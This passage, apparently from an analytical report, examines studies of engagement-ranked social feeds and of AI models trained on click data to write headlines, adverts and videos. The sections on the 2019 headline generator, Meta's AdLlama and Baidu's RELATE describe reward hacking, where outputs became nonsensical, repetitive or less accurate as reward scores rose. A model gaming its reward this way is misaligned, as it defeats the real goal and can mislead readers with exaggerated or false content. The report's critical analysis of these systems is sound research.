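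The third feed is based on the idea that a few people write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. If five people in a network of 100 write half the posts, a chronological feed gives them half the space. An engagement ranker gives them more if their posts provoke replies.

The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, puts the rise in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may mainly reflect outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political, and a 57.3% rise from that level would bring the share to almost two in five. The diversified feed showed people less toxic, outraged and political content than the engagement feed, both before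 and after the election.

People with the engagement feed also came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party. They misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction. In the press release, Brady says that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they thought others were less tolerant than they were. The second version is more likely, because the release calls the direction unexpected. It also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often come with a fight in the replies, which may lead a reader to conclude that everyone disapproves.

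After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Northwestern's accounts of the study give no figures for time spent, so a company could not use the result to estimate how much viewing it would lose. The researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and it probably held attention less well than a ranker Meta has tuned for years. Bluesky's users lean left, which also limits the findings.

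It is also unclear which part of the diversified feed produced its effects. According to Kellogg Insight, the algorithm did not moderate content and only reduced the influence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies, but the press release lists toxicity among the things the algorithm ranked down. If the release is right, some of the fall in toxicity came directly from that rule rather than from exposure to a wider range of people.

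In four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking made people overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. An alternative ranking that favoured posts approved by both sides reduced such content, but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

### Moving partisan hostility down the feed

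In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of only one kind of content on X. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American Democrats and Republicans whose For You feeds were at least 5% political posts, and 1,256 completed the study.

An extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship, and biased judgement of politicised facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

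The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. After that, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds in the other. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and occasionally answered questions in the feed about their mood.

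| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (95% confidence interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

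Two degrees is a small change for one person, though Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and the effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in mood did not show up in the survey after the study, and nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

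The 2020 experiments on Facebook found no such effect, perhaps because they reduced exposure to hostile content by much less. Their chronological feed removed uncivil posts amounting to about 1.4% of what people saw. Piccardi's extension removed hostile posts amounting to nearly 10% from the top of the feed, although the two studies defined hostility differently.

The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the published version, however, people with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw.

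### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Piccardi's participants could still find hostile posts if they scrolled far enough. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts altogether. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. A classifier predicted what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive somebody out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, which was 7% of posts, comments and replies.

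Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of nine engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social networks such as Reddit, so a platform that cleans up its feed may send some users to competitors.

The lost advertising revenue is small per person. Facebook adverts cost $6.72 per thousand showings in 2022, and participants saw 2.3 fewer a day, a loss of about 1.5 cents a day or $5.60 a year. Across 100 million such users, the loss would exceed half a billion dollars a year. These figures are rough, because most people use Facebook less on a desktop computer than these volunteers did.

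The people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The effect could build up if a platform applied the change to everybody, because each user's milder posts would appear in other users' feeds.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people examined why toxicity holds attention. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for it. They found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there was weak evidence that they wanted more money to read posts like it. However, they found a post with swearing more entertaining than its clean equivalent. The hateful posts, at least, resemble the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which lengthens a visit without making it more worthwhile.

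#### An unexpected effect on mental health

A later experiment weakens the case for hiding toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without toxic posts, people's symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control group's, a larger difference than the improvement other researchers found when people left Facebook. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

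Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the group whose toxic posts were hidden. The researchers hid the same amount of randomly chosen harmless content from another group, whose mental health did not change, so missing posts alone do not explain the result. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from large accounts, and greater for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues suggest that people learn what their friends care about even from angry posts, and feel cut off when those posts are hidden. They propose labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

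The study had a fairly small sample and nobody has repeated it yet, but it shows that a platform should measure wellbeing directly instead of assuming that a more polite feed will improve it.

### Five alternatives on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which changed Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers picked two of the alternatives themselves and three through a competition:

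- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took a typically conservative view, or the reverse.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.
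- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Individually, only *Add News* (0.044) and the alternative that also moved toxic posts down (0.042) had a significant effect. The experiment found no effect on support for partisan violence or on wellbeing. Even *Add News* did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news.

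The effect on use differed by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray told Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, that the researchers do not know why. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. This could happen even on a platform that ranks for engagement, because a formula that adds up predicted reactions to individual posts can leave out the annoyance that makes people close the app.

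Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed and may have pushed out posts that people valued.

Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so a platform making the same changes might see larger effects. As in the 2020 experiments, publishers and politicians had no reason to adapt.

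### How other signals enter a ranker

A platform can pursue these aims while still ranking partly on predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 experts from universities and seven large platforms. Most platforms start from a weighted sum of predicted actions, then add terms for other signals.

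A quality rating scores the item itself, regardless of who is looking at it. For example, Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post offers knowledge or advice. Survey signals work like YouTube's predicted star ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop reported using surveys about individual items.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company trains a model with few survey answers. Meta asks some viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well a video matches their interests. It then trains a small model to predict the answer from the main ranker's predictions of likes, watch time and other actions. Because it starts from these predictions, the small model has to learn only which combinations of reactions signal real interest, not how people react to videos in general. In a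 test on more than 10 million users, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Retention is whether people come back to the platform. A single video has little effect on that, so rankers need a more immediate signal. In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked viewers how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicts next-day returns raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time or matched their interests did not significantly improve the model.

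The team trained a model to predict *p*, the probability that a viewer would say they were likely to return, and used it to adjust the ordinary ranking score:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β · (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

The constants α and β set the strength of the adjustment. In an invented example, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a stunt video has a base score of 1.00 and *p* = 0.18, and a cooking lesson has a base score of 0.85 and *p* = 0.80. The stunt drops to 1.00 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90, while the lesson rises to 0.95 and ranks first. Videos with *p* between 0.38 and 0.76 keep their scores because the model's predictions for them are too uncertain. The team chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of predictions above the upper one and 60% of those below the lower one would be right.

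In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The question still measures something the company wants. A person who expects to return to a feed they would rather give up should truthfully answer "very likely".

Bridging scores reward approval from people who usually disagree. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans like one post, while 25% of each group like another. Averaging the two rates puts the first post ahead, 31% to 25%. Multiplying them puts the second ahead, 0.0625 to 0.012, because a post cannot score well if either side rejects it.

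X uses a more elaborate version of this idea in Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, and Meta announced its own version in January 2025, according to CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* (2025). Ranking the feed this way goes further. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported a pilot to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives. X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help it highlight such posts, Social Media Today reported.

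### Sparse answers and organised complaints

Predictions of survey answers can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its model explains only about 4% of the variation. Answers also vary with wording, such as whether people are asked if a post makes them angry or if it would make others angry. On five-point scales, people mostly choose four or five.

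A weak signal can still help when a platform applies it to billions of rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Buttons are easier to manipulate than surveys, because the platform chooses at random whom to survey. Groups of users can report or block an account together to reduce its reach, so some platforms cap the effect of these signals or give less weight to users they do not trust. Cunningham and colleagues point out that likes and comments can also be manipulated, so engagement ranking has the same weakness.

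### Who chooses the values

Someone has to decide what counts as toxic, constructive or hostile. Piccardi's list includes opposition to bipartisanship, which some voters would consider a reasonable position. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led them to reorder posts rather than remove any. But few people scroll far enough to find a post at the bottom of a feed, so reordering only partly addresses those concerns.

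A company can also choose a survey question because it expects a particular result. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial change.

One alternative is to let users choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. However, few people change such settings. When Meta offered an option to hide like counts, 0.72% of people used it, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Whoever sets the default therefore largely decides for users. This is equally true of engagement ranking, whose designers decided how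 much a reply counts. Ranking by users' stated preferences, which Milli and colleagues tested, relies less on the designers' values but can favour posts from a user's own side.

### Short tests and long-term revenue

How much engagement a platform loses depends heavily on how much of its engagement ranking it gives up. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Adding another signal to the existing ranker reduces engagement much less, and the platform may even recover the loss eventually.

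In one test, Facebook removed many of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, though the company reported that it eventually rose. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have made both quality measures look like mistakes.

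These results come from the companies, which are most likely to keep and publicise the signals that turned out to be profitable, so they do not show that every improvement is profitable. The toxic-content experiment caused a substantial loss of advertising, but it lasted only six weeks, too short to tell whether users would eventually have come back more often. Higher advert prices could offset this loss if advertisers valued a cleaner feed, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that they do. Average advert prices on Twitter fell after Musk bought it, then rose above their earlier level by 2024.

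Companies have little reason to adopt a better feed voluntarily if it costs them money. Jason Burton tested alternative algorithms in another 2026 experiment, and he and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. California limits the use of past behaviour to personalise minors' feeds, but doesn't specify what platforms should rank for instead.

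## Meta's ad-writing model trained on clicks

A model that writes adverts can produce new text, unlike the feeds described so far, which only show what people have already written. Training pushes it towards whatever wording the reward model scores highly, including wording that nobody has read or reacted to.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in a generator than in a ranker. When a ranker overrates a post, people scroll past it, and the logs soon record that. A generator trained on stored data gets only the reward model's prediction, so no reader reactions can correct the score of a bad sentence during training.

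### Sensational headlines and popular replies

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) met this problem several years before Meta did. In *Clickbait?*, they trained a model to write sensational Chinese headlines. They had no click data, so they used about 170,000 heavily commented headlines from Tencent News as examples of sensational writing, and headlines from a summarising program as examples of dull writing. They trained a small network to tell the two apart and used its score to reward the headline model. The network correctly classified 65% of 100 headlines that people had labelled.

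When the researchers trained a generator to maximise this score, it produced a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". The network gave it 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues fixed this by mixing the reward with ordinary imitation of human headlines:

loss = (1 − s) · reward loss + s · imitation loss

Here *s* is the network's score for the headline a person wrote for the same article. The generator mainly learned to copy that headline if it was already sensational, and mainly learned from the reward if it was dull.

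Ten annotators then judged headlines for 50 articles. They called the new generator's headlines sensational 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary summariser and 57.8% for human writers. The new headlines shared almost as many words with the human versions as the summariser's did, but headlines can share many words and still differ in meaning. For one article, the summariser's headline was about the trap of India's economic recovery, while the new generator's was a question about whether India would become the next China.

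Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, rewarded a headline generator for both attractiveness and faithfulness by combining a popularity score, learned from comment counts on Daily Mail articles, with word overlap with the real headline. In a survey of 73 people, 63% of choices favoured this generator's headlines over those of a similar one trained without the popularity score, and people found the two about equally relevant. But the score was a poor measure of attractiveness. It rated only 24.5% of the real headlines as attractive, a smaller share than for any of the generators, including those trained without it.

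Yu, Li and Xu (2024), in *PopALM*, trained a language model to write replies rather than headlines, using likes instead of comments as the measure of engagement. They wanted to forecast how the public would react to an event, so they trained the model to write the kind of reply that rises to the top on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. As is usual, they fine-tuned the model on good examples, here the ten most popular replies to each post, and used likes to judge which of two replies to the same post was better.

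A reply may collect likes because it came early or because its author is famous. To reduce this noise, PopALM adds a bonus for resembling real popular replies and trains on only the highest-scoring third of the replies it generates. Yu and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of uncertainty in the reward model, but this filter does not remove bad replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

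Human raters gave PopALM's replies 2.89 out of 5 for likely popularity, compared with 1.75 for the original language model and 2.26 for one trained without these extra steps. The replies were also more specific, though slightly less informative than the original model's. In reply to a post about a volunteer who leaked exam questions, the original model summarised the facts, while PopALM wrote "Volunteers need training. Fair exams should be a guarantee!" The researchers did not post the replies on Weibo, so the number of likes they would have received is unknown.

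### Seven million pairs of adverts

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how Meta used click records for millions of adverts to train a model called AdLlama, which it could test on its live platform. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a feature of the software that businesses use to buy adverts on Facebook. An advertiser types the text of an advert, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them and run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

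When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, its model was trained only to imitate good adverts. Meta had fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on rewrites by a version ten times larger, which followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A second imitation model also learned from rewrites by human contractors, but neither model was trained on clicks.

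The click data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several handwritten texts on one advert while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions. They paired texts from the same advert and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

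A reward model learned to give each text a score *r*, such that

P(text A beats text B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by 0.4 has a 60% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners more probable.

The team also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts. For example, two versions of a dentist's advert might get click-through rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, and two versions of a game's advert 5.0% and 5.5%. A model that predicted 1.1% for both dental texts and 5.25% for both game texts would account for more than 99% of the variation in click rates. But it would have learned only to recognise the product, so an ad writer couldn't use it to choose between the dental texts. When a model is trained on pairs of texts that sell the same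 product, it can improve only by learning about the wording.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the labels are noisy. If one text has a true click rate of 3.2% and the other 3.0%, and each gets 2,000 impressions, the worse text will get more clicks about 36% of the time by chance. Even a perfect judge of adverts would then agree with only 64% of the labels. The older feature also adjusted delivery during the test, so one version may have won because it reached people who click more, rather than because of its wording.

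### Training against the reward model

AdLlama started as the second imitation model and practised on a collection of about 5.5 million human-written texts. For each original text *x* and new version *y*, training tried to increase

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The third subtracts α for each token (a word or part of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts. Longer texts may have done well in advertisers' tests, or the reward model may have overrated them. If α were 0.01, adding 40 tokens would lower the score by 0.4 points, so the longer version would be worth writing only if the reward model gave it at least a 60% chance of beating the shorter one.

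The penalties did not fully prevent reward hacking. After a certain point in training, the score kept rising but the adverts became irrelevant or repetitive, much like the Chinese headlines of 2019. To decide which saved version of the model to release, Jiang and colleagues checked the first reward model against a second one trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of outputs.

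### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the second imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the gain is probably real but could be very small or nearly twice the reported figure.

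The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates, budgets and industries. Without the adjustment, the click rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%. The adjusted figure is safer because a few large advertisers with unusually popular adverts could have ended up in the AdLlama group by chance.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they did not create significantly more adverts. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers were more willing to use the model's suggestions.

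Randomising advertisers is a good way to measure the effect of Meta giving businesses a different tool. The comparison covers all the new adverts that advertisers created to prompt an action such as a purchase or sign-up, including those they wrote themselves, so it isn't biased towards AdLlama by counting only the suggestions they liked.

But the design does not isolate the effect of better writing, because extra versions give the delivery system more to choose from. Suppose the click rates of different versions average 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and Meta always finds the best one. The best of three versions will average 3.25% and the best of four 3.31%. That relative gain of 1.7%, with no improvement in the writing, would explain part of the 6.7% but not most of it.

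The test also does not show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. The imitation model had never learned from click data, and fine-tuning it on the winning text from each pair might have produced some of the same gain. The result does not mean that people would click on more adverts overall if every business used AdLlama. Facebook users saw adverts from both groups, so some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have been ones that other advertisers would otherwise have received.

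### Clicks without purchases

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for conversion rate, the share of impressions that lead to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants. They used clicks because conversions are rare. If 3% of viewers click and 2% of those buy something, an advert with 2,000 impressions gets 60 clicks but only about one purchase, too few to tell which of two texts sells better.

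A text can also attract people who will not buy. With a click rate of 3.1%, 100,000 impressions bring 3,100 visitors, and if 2% of them buy, the advertiser makes 62 sales. A 6.7% increase in the click rate brings about 3,308 visitors, but if the share who buy fell to 1.87%, the advertiser would still make 62 sales. The paper calls its result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it does not establish this because it reports no purchases.

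The paper also reports no test of whether the adverts were truthful or whether Facebook's users were satisfied with them. Meta had reason to check their accuracy, because the paper says that machine-written training examples contained more hallucinations (invented details) than human-written ones. The training objective has no term for truth, so the model's reward would rise if it changed "some items reduced" to "everything half price" and more people clicked.

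The advertiser has to approve each text, which guards against false claims about the business but less so against exaggeration, since the advertiser wants clicks too. The limitations discussed in the paper are mostly different. The model learned from one batch of old data, and training did not account for creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone or the variety of adverts that users see.

The Chinese search company Baidu has tried rewarding conversions instead of clicks. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an ad-writing model on the predicted chance that a viewer would click and then convert. They added one kind of reward at a time and compared the versions after the same number of training steps. The last version kept all the rewards but applied some penalties only to the words that had caused them.

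| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Accuracy, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, word-level penalties | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the adverts became repetitive and scored much worse on the measure that includes accuracy. Rewarding sales therefore does not ensure accurate adverts. Rewarding quality as well removed most of the predicted gain. Some of that gain was probably not real, because the network that predicted conversions was scoring increasingly unusual text.

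In a live test, the finished system raised conversions by 9.2% over Baidu's older ad writer. A model that had only imitated selected adverts, including ones with many clicks, raised them by 5.3%. The finished system therefore produced about 3.7% more conversions than the imitation model.

### How often "shocking" appears

Jiang and colleagues published no analysis of how AdLlama's wording differed from the imitation model's. Researchers at Yale did examine wording when they trained a model on Upworthy's headline tests, the same data in which negative words were linked to slightly more clicks. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after standard fine-tuning on the results, the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more hyperbolic and used a narrower vocabulary. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reported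 that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

Even a moderate preference for the word among readers can produce this increase. The Yale team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on pairs without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In that solution, a reward advantage of *r* multiplies the odds of an output by exp(r/β). A rise from 0.7% to 43.7% of headlines multiplies the odds by about 110, which requires r/β to be 4.7. If β were 0.1, *r* would be 0.47, equivalent to winning 62% of comparisons. The original tests measured reactions to the word when it was rare, and readers may tire of it once it is common.

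To address this, the Yale researchers had a language model suggest why one headline had beaten another, and kept the explanations that further test results supported. One explanation, according to ScienceBlog, was that an intriguing story sustains attention. The researchers then supplied these explanations during fine-tuning. Sudhir reported that this preserved the vocabulary and that human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines.

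*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and steers its output with two smaller models, one that favours engaging wording and another that penalises clickbait. The clickbait examples came from a language model prompted to exaggerate, so they may not resemble the clickbait that publishers write.

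### Meta's return to live testing

A newer system at Meta also leaves the language model unchanged and uses live tests to pick the winning text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a language model writes five alternatives to a human-written text. A ranking model trained on the advertiser's past experiments orders them. The language model then critiques the ordered list and writes five more. The best candidates go to human reviewers and then into a live experiment, which gradually sends more traffic to the versions that do well.

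The team stopped after one round of revision because more rounds made the texts worse, as measured by a second ranking model trained on separate experiments. The texts' average score from this model rose by 0.355 after the first round, but after three rounds it was only 0.160 above the starting point.

In the largest experiment, Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email, 40 written by AI and ten by humans, to 5.1 million people. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human version, and the six most successful emails were all AI-written. But because AI wrote most of the versions, it would have taken all six top places about 24% of the time even if AI and human texts had been equally good overall. No more than half of the AI versions beat the average human one, so the advantage came from a few very good texts among many ordinary ones.

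The ranking model could not have found them alone. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human version, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. This suggests that training a generator directly against such a model can be risky. Meta trained AdLlama this way, although AdLlama's reward model learned from a much larger set of adverts. *LOLA* (2024) offers a way to limit the effect of wrong predictions when choosing among headlines. It treats a language model's prediction as though it came from a certain number of extra impressions, so that real clicks can eventually outweigh a wrong one.

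In two smaller experiments at Meta, AI had an advantage of 46.7% with push notifications and 36.2% with another email. Lee and colleagues again reported engagement but not purchases, which they say are noisier and take longer to measure.

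## Kuaishou's generated video ads

Engineers have also begun to train video generators on engagement. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that Kuaishou uses for adverts on its short-video app, which has more than 400 million daily users. The system predicts what kind of video a person would respond to and then makes one, so it can serve an interest that no existing video covers.

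### From a prediction to a finished advert

One example in the paper is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care, household goods and bargains. When she opens the app, a recommender predicts two short series of codes for her, one describing a video's content, such as its subject, and the other its style, such as its rhythm and atmosphere. It predicts each code from her profile, past behaviour and the codes it has already chosen. This takes about a tenth of a second.

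The codes come from existing videos. A network turns each video into two embeddings, one for content and one for style, and approximates each embedding in stages. The first code identifies the closest of 8,192 stored embeddings, the next identifies the best match for the remaining error, and so on, much as 7.36 is 7 plus 0.3 plus 0.06. Training discourages overlap between content and style, so that the system can change the mood of a baby-care video without changing its subject.

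A language model with 8 billion parameters then turns the codes and the advertiser's product information into a shot list, with instructions for scenes, camera movement and pacing. It learned by imitating scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos. A larger language model assembles the advert using video generators and other tools. It plans the pictures, then matches speech and music to them, then adds subtitles and effects. This stage takes about three minutes and allows at most two rounds of revision.

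Generating a video takes three minutes, too long to keep a viewer waiting, so Kuaishou stores finished videos under their codes. If a stored video matches the woman's content and style codes, the app shows it immediately. If only the content matches, she sees that video while the system queues a version in the missing style. If no content matches, she sees the nearest available video and the system queues a new one. She may see an advert that the system made earlier for somebody else with the same predicted interests.

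### Feedback as the goal, quality as a condition

Cheng and colleagues train the system with reinforcement learning. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for an output is

R = F − λₐ · max(0, τₐ − A) − λq · max(0, τq − Q)

*F* is user feedback, which combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with a ranking model's predictions of engagement. It includes predictions because real reactions are rare and arrive late. *A* measures how well the output matches the predicted interests. *Q* measures the video's quality, including its appearance, the timing of its sound and the design of its subtitles and effects. Each τ is a minimum standard, and each λ sets the penalty for falling short of it.

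Suppose the minimum quality is 0.7, the penalty weight is 2, and two videos both match the user's interests well enough. A plain video with feedback of 0.50 and quality of 0.75 scores 0.50. A flashier one with feedback of 0.60 and quality of 0.60 scores 0.60 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the flashier video's quality rises to 0.70, it scores 0.60 and beats the plain one. Raising quality above 0.70 doesn't increase a video's score any further, but getting more clicks still does.

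For the model that assembles the video, Cheng and colleagues set the minimums for quality and for matching interests 1.1 standard deviations above the average score of videos made before reinforcement learning. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 14% of those earlier videos would have met each minimum. Training adjusts the penalty weights automatically in response to violations, so nobody has to guess the right weights in advance. The recommender has a lower minimum for matching interests, and neither it nor the model that writes shot lists has a minimum for quality.

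Neither condition covers accuracy or the viewer's welfare. An advert could exaggerate what a pram can do and still look good, keep its sound in sync and match an interest in baby care. The product information should discourage false claims, but no term in the reward compares the finished video with that information. Kuaishou may review adverts separately, but the generator is not trained to pass such a review. Matching viewers' interests does not protect them from their own impulses, because the system infers those interests from their behaviour.

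### What the revenue test measured

Kuaishou compared versions of the system in live A/B tests of advertising revenue.

| System | Revenue compared with the older pipeline | Revenue compared with the code-predicting recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Code-predicting recommender, existing videos | +3.53% | – |
| The same with separate content and style codes, existing videos | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

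Nearly half of the 1.87% gain that Cheng and colleagues attribute to personalised video generation appeared in a version that used improved codes but still chose from existing videos. The full system's revenue was about 0.96% higher than that version's (1.0546 / 1.0446), which is the combined gain from all the other changes. The 5.46% figure is an even worse measure of generation's effect, because it also includes the gain from replacing the older recommender.

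The remaining 0.96% combines the effects of having new videos, the shot lists, the assembly process and reinforcement learning, which also changed the recommender. To isolate the effect of the engagement reward, Kuaishou would have to compare its generator with an otherwise identical one trained without user feedback. In offline tests, the researchers examined the quality and interest terms but always kept feedback as the main objective. The engagement reward could therefore account for most of the 0.96% or for none of it. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for the revenue figures.

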